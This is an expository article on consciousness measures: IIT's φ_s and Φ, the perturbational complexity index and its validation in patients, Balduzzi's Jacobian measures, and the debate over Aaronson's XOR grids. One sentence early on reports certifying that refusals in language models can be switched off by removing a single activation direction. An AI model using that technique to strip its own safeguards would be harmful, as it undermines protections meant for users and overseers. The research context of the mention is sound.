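The jumps follow from the rule for choosing a cut, so there is no reason to expect them to disappear in larger networks, where they could even be larger. When one cut replaces another, φ_s changes by the ratio of the numbers of connections they sever, unless the cap applies. A cut of n units severs between n − 1 and n(n − 1) connections, so the ratio can be at most 4 for four units but could reach 20 for 20 units. It is unknown whether jumps that large occur, or whether jumps become more frequent as networks grow. The shares are slightly higher at five units, but the difference is too small to extrapolate from.

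The certificates are harder to extend. The experimenter must know which networks make the claim false. For the parity networks, He and colleagues could describe those networks exactly because only six of the 150 cuts matter. No such description exists for a trained network. The certificates also take the units, time step and system borders as given, so they don't establish whether IIT would select that system. With open weights, a researcher could work out the transition probabilities of a network of simple on-off units without running trials, but would still have to search the cuts or prove a lower bound, as Mayeux did for rings of XOR units.

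He and colleagues applied their general method to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223 claims about how many attention heads are enough to carry an answer. In a separate test of five of these models, they certified all 30 claims about switching refusals off or on by removing or adding a single direction in the activations. Each trial changes some activations and either succeeds or fails, however large the model is, whereas φ_s depends on the probabilities of all the model's joint states.

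## Whether a high value is evidence of consciousness

A proxy can be useful without tracking φ_s or Φ, so long as it tracks consciousness. Thermometers worked long before physicists could say what temperature was, because their makers could calibrate them at two agreed points, melting ice and boiling water. Researchers who study people can calibrate a measure of integration in a similar way, by asking someone who is awake, or has just woken up, whether they were experiencing anything. If the measure separates the cases where the answer is yes from those where it is no, it deserves some trust whatever its relation to the exact theory. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) provides the best support for this view.

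### From a magnetic pulse to a number

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) describes a measure meant to work even if a patient cannot see, hear or move. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into a patch of cortex, and 60 electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers repeat the pulse 150 times or more and average the recordings, which cancels most of the activity that the pulse did not cause.

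Software then estimates the electric current at thousands of places in the cortex. Each place gets a 1 at every moment when the pulse has changed its current significantly, and a 0 otherwise. The result is a table of zeros and ones covering the first 300 milliseconds. A compression algorithm, Lempel-Ziv, counts the distinct patterns in the table, and

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries and H is the entropy of an entry, given the share of ones. Dividing by H stops the index from rising merely because more of the cortex responds. A table of random entries scores about 1.

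Few patterns appear if the response stays near the coil or if the whole cortex responds in unison. One volunteer showed both effects during sleep. A pulse of 90 volts per metre gave a PCI of 0.51 while the volunteer was awake. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per metre during sleep activated much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds, but the regions all responded in the same way and PCI was only 0.23.

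The index measures only the activity that the pulse triggers, so noise that reaches two regions from a common source hardly affects it. Such noise can distort whole-minus-sum φ and stochastic interaction, which use spontaneous activity.

### Validation in people

Casali and colleagues computed PCI in 208 sessions with 52 people.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
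| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia or deep sedation (three drugs) | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show only reflexes, while minimally conscious patients sometimes do things on purpose. People with locked-in syndrome, who are fully aware but can communicate only by moving their eyes, had PCI scores as high as those of healthy volunteers. One sleeper had a PCI of 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, so the index does not simply measure whether someone is awake.

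*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) set a threshold for its index using data from 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. The threshold separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) gives the threshold as 0.31 and reports that the conscious cases included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine.

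The perfect score is weaker evidence than a result on new patients would be, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the threshold to fit those same 150 people. When they applied it to new patients, it identified 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious (94.7 per cent). With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent. Sinitsyn and colleagues then used the same threshold on 24 patients in Moscow, and 11 of the 12 who were minimally conscious scored above it. The two people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses, although one had also worked on the 2016 study.

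Neither study can establish how often the index wrongly indicates consciousness in patients. Nine of Casarotto's 43 vegetative patients scored above the threshold, as did four of Sinitsyn's 11 in Moscow. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong. After six months, one of Sinitsyn's four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the outcome of the fourth was unknown. Even recovery would be weak evidence that a patient was conscious when tested, since the patient could have regained consciousness afterwards.

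Recent clinical work has moved to patients in the first days or weeks after an injury. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier, Cambareri and colleagues, 2026) describes one critically ill patient whom other tests had placed in a vegetative state, but whose response to the pulse showed signs of consciousness. A trial that began in November 2024 is due to enrol 120 such patients and finish in 2029, according to BiotechHunter's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*. An entry on TrialX, apparently for the same trial, lists its aim as detecting 95 per cent of conscious patients.

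The trial will classify patients by their behaviour and by brain recordings made while they try to follow instructions. But *Covert Brain Complexity in the Intensive Care Unit*, the preprint of the single-patient report, points out that a conscious patient may lack the hearing, language or attention to follow instructions. The trial would classify that patient as unconscious and would count a high PCI as an error, even though it was correct.

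A variant of PCI has also given lower values in people who are plainly conscious. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, tested people with early Alzheimer's disease, and Neuroscience News reports that the patients' responses were less complex than those of healthy older adults. The patients may have been less conscious, or the disease may only have damaged their memory and attention. An index can separate conscious from unconscious people well and still be a poor scale for comparing two conscious people.

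### The step from brains to machines

A researcher could easily compute PCI for an artificial network by nudging one unit, recording which others change at each step and compressing the resulting table. But comparing the result with the 0.31 threshold would give no evidence about whether the network is conscious.

A high score on the perturbational complexity index is evidence that a patient is conscious because nearly all conscious people score above 0.31 and nearly all unconscious people score below it. The same rates should roughly apply to the patient, who has a damaged version of the same kind of brain. For machines, both rates are unknown, because there is no group of machines that everyone agrees are conscious and no group that has lost consciousness and regained it. A language model can describe an experience, but it learned to produce such descriptions from human text, so its reports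 can't be used to calibrate the index as reports from people woken from sleep can.

The threshold could fail badly when applied to a cipher. AES, which is widely used, scrambles a block of 128 bits in ten rounds. Flipping one bit of the input changes about half the bits from the second round onwards, in no visible pattern. A table of those changes has a PCI close to 1, well above that of any healthy volunteer, yet φ_s is zero if engineers build the ten rounds as separate circuits, each feeding the next. High complexity after a disturbance is informative in a brain partly because brains don't scramble signals the way a cipher does.

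A theory might bridge the gap. If IIT explained why PCI works in people, it would also determine which other systems the result extends to. But Barrett and colleagues note that the PCI results do not favor IIT over other theories. The choice of theory matters for machines, because a computer program might do the broadcasting that global workspace theory requires, whereas under IIT consciousness depends on the chips that run the program.

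Barrett and colleagues describe a planned experiment that comes closer to testing what is specific to IIT. Researchers would disable neurons that were already silent and check whether experience changes. IIT predicts that it can, because a silent neuron that could have fired contributes to the causal structure and a disabled one does not. Most other theories would predict no change. Perfectly silent neurons are hard to find because activity in a living brain never quite falls to zero. The test also does not involve calculating φ_s, so success would support one of IIT's central claims without confirming its formula.

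### What Balduzzi predicts for the Jacobian measures

Balduzzi proposes to estimate transparency and integrity from the same kind of data as PCI. Each stimulated site gives one column of a response matrix, which estimates the Jacobian when the pulses are weak. He says his measures would fail if integral rank, the product of transparency and integrity, did not rise and fall with experience across waking, dreaming and anaesthesia.

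| Condition | Integrity | Transparency | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless non-REM sleep | low | high | low |
| Propofol anaesthesia | low | no separate prediction | low |
| Generalised seizure | high | low | low, if the response is uniform |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | left open | left open | high |
| Severed corpus callosum | none measurable between the hemispheres | no separate prediction | not tested in the studies above |

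The predictions for sleep and propofol would not distinguish the new measures from PCI, because Balduzzi expects integral rank to be low in both states, as PCI is. He also predicts that responses will stay integrated for less time in non-REM sleep and anaesthesia. Casali and colleagues found something similar for PCI, which stopped growing about 100 milliseconds after the pulse in unconscious people but kept growing in awake people.

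Seizures are a more useful test because PCI would be low both in a generalised seizure and in dreamless sleep, but the Jacobian measures should show a different reason in each. During the seizure, activity across the brain locks into one pattern, so every site responds but only along one direction, and transparency should be low. In dreamless sleep, local processing continues while the connections between regions weaken, so integrity should be low.

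Ketamine anesthesia is a test of whether the measures agree with PCI. People under ketamine don't respond, but the benchmark counted them as conscious because they could report experiences afterwards. If integral rank fell as far under ketamine as it does under propofol, it would disagree with both PCI and those reports.

Cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, might show the difference between the measures most clearly, although Balduzzi lists this case among the points where he agrees with IIT. A pulse to the left hemisphere could still set off a varied response across that hemisphere, so PCI might stay above 0.31, while integrity for both hemispheres together should drop to the level that noise alone produces. PCI is computed for one stimulation site at a time, so it can miss a division that a matrix with columns from both hemispheres would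 reveal.

Balduzzi reports no test of these predictions on brain data. Existing recordings would be of limited help, because Casali and colleagues targeted only five areas of cortex, and a matrix with five columns cannot have a transparency above 5. The response also depends on the strength of the pulse. In the sleeping volunteer, the weaker pulse caused a local response, as Balduzzi predicts for sleep, but the stronger one caused a widespread and uniform response, which he predicts for a seizure. The weaker pulse is the right one to use because a Jacobian describes small disturbances, but its effects are harder to tell from noise.

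### Simple systems with high scores

The opposite worry is that a measure of integration gives high values to systems that almost nobody believes are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in his 2014 essay *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist*. He thought a theory of which systems are conscious should at least get the obvious cases right, though he accepted that nobody can yet explain why anything is conscious.

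His first example is a system whose state is a list of n numbers, each between 0 and p − 1, where p is prime. At each step, the system only multiplies the list by a fixed matrix and keeps the remainders after division by p. Circuits that correct errors on compact discs do similar arithmetic.

Aaronson measured integration much as the 2004 version of IIT does, by counting the bits of noise that pass between two groups of units. For this system, the number of bits in each direction is log₂ p times the rank of the block of the matrix that connects the two groups. In some matrices, every such block has the highest possible rank. With such a matrix, 1,000 units and p = 2,003, splitting the system in half gives about 5,500 bits each way, or 11,000 in total. Adding more units raises the total without limit, even though the system only performs matrix multiplication.

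Under the formulas of IIT 4.0, Aaronson's example no longer guarantees an enormous φ_s. If the system has no noise and every unit depends on every other, the loss from a cut is log₂ p, or 11 ibits, for each unit that loses an input. Isolating one unit's inputs and separating all 1,000 units then tie for the smallest loss per connection, and the tie rule selects the larger loss, which makes φ_s about 11,000 ibits. If the units differ even slightly in reliability, the tie breaks and φ_s falls to about 11 ibits, however many units there are. The objection doesn't require an enormous φ_s, though, because the theory measures the amount of consciousness by Φ, and Mayeux's ring of XOR gates proves that Φ can be enormous in a very simple system.

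Aaronson's other example uses on-off XOR gates wired as an expander graph. Each gate has only a few connections, yet splitting the gates into two groups always cuts a number of connections at least proportional to the size of the smaller group. If the proportion is one tenth, splitting a million gates in half cuts at least 50,000 connections. Barrett and colleagues discuss the argument in terms of "expander grids", meaning flat grids where each gate connects to its nearest neighbours. A flat grid is not really an expander, since a straight line through the middle of a million gates cuts only 1,000 connections, but that number still grows with the grid.

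Tononi accepted the conclusion. He replied the same year that a large enough network of this kind would be conscious, and that even a flat grid would do in place of an expander. In his view, intuitions about grids carry little weight, since similar intuitions would wrongly suggest that the cerebellum is important for consciousness. He suggested that looking at a blank wall gives some idea of what a grid might experience. The wall seems empty but spread out in space, with every spot next to others. He and Andrew Haun later developed this into an account of why space feels extended, based on grid-like areas of the visual cortex.

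Tononi's reply is reasonable for someone who has independent grounds to believe IIT, since physicists often accept strange consequences of a theory that has passed hard tests. But the evidence from patients supports a general link between integration and consciousness, not the specific formula that implies the grid is conscious. Someone who defends a proxy only because it works in people can't use Tononi's reply either, because they have no theory to justify overruling intuition about a grid and no data on grids.

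### The same problem for integral rank

The Hadamard transform adds and subtracts its n inputs in n different combinations, and engineers use it to compress images. Its Jacobian is a Hadamard matrix, and Balduzzi's formula gives that matrix the highest possible integral rank, n, so a transform with 1,024 inputs scores 1,024. The random processing stage in his model of the eye averages 9.4 for 16 inputs, where a Hadamard transform would score 16.

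His rule for finding subjects offers some protection. It also uses the Jacobian with respect to a network's weights. In a single layer, each weight affects only one output, so this Jacobian splits into separate blocks and the layer does not count as one system.

The protection is easy to get around. If each input passes through an adjustable volume control before the transform, with every control set to 1 and all input signals equal in size, both Jacobians are Hadamard matrices, up to a change of sign or scale, and have an integral rank of n. Removing any control or output lowers the score, and treating two moments as one system reduces it to zero because nothing carries over between them. A system made of 1,024 volume controls and some addition is therefore a candidate subject under Balduzzi's definition.

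He could reply that "candidate" is the important word. He asks in his paper how a system's experience would be structured "if it has any", and he limits comparisons to similar models. That answers the objection, but it gives up integral rank as evidence that a machine is conscious. A high value would only describe the experience of a system that someone had already shown to be conscious.

### Whether Φ measures the amount of consciousness

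Barrett and colleagues argue that much of the trouble with grids comes from treating Φ as a single scale of consciousness. In IIT, Φ is the quantity of consciousness at one moment, whereas states such as sleep and wakefulness last much longer and differ in several ways. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing these states with three quantities: the average of Φ over time, how much the cause-effect structure varies, and how complex that structure is.

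A grid whose gates are all off would have a high average Φ, but its structure would never change and would be about as uniform as possible. On IIT's account of space, it would correspond to an empty expanse, without even a sense of time passing. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such a grid is only minimally conscious, however large it is. They say it would have one experience when someone first assembled it and no more while it stayed inactive.

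This makes the grid less of a problem for IIT, but only if it stays inactive. If one gate in a ring of 20 of Mayeux's XOR units is switched on, the number of units that are on goes 1, 3, 3, 5, 3 over the next few steps. The structure can then vary, so the argument has to rest on its complexity, for which Barrett and colleagues give no formula. They also concede that some people will find any consciousness in a grid implausible.

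Their proposal does help with comparisons between systems. If Φ grows as fast as its proven lower bound between Mayeux's rings of 20 and 40 units, then treating Φ as an amount of consciousness would make the larger ring conscious to a degree unknown in human life. It is easier to believe that the larger ring's structure has more parts and relations, most of them alike.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest keeping the word "consciousness" for structures above some level of complexity, and calling the rest "proto-consciousness". Without such a threshold, we would learn very little from a positive value, because under IIT all matter belongs to some complex and most complexes are tiny. They don't specify the threshold. They also doubt that any set of quantities drawn from the cause-effect structure could cover everything people want to know about a mind, such as whether it has a sense of self,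 can reflect on its own thoughts or can suffer.
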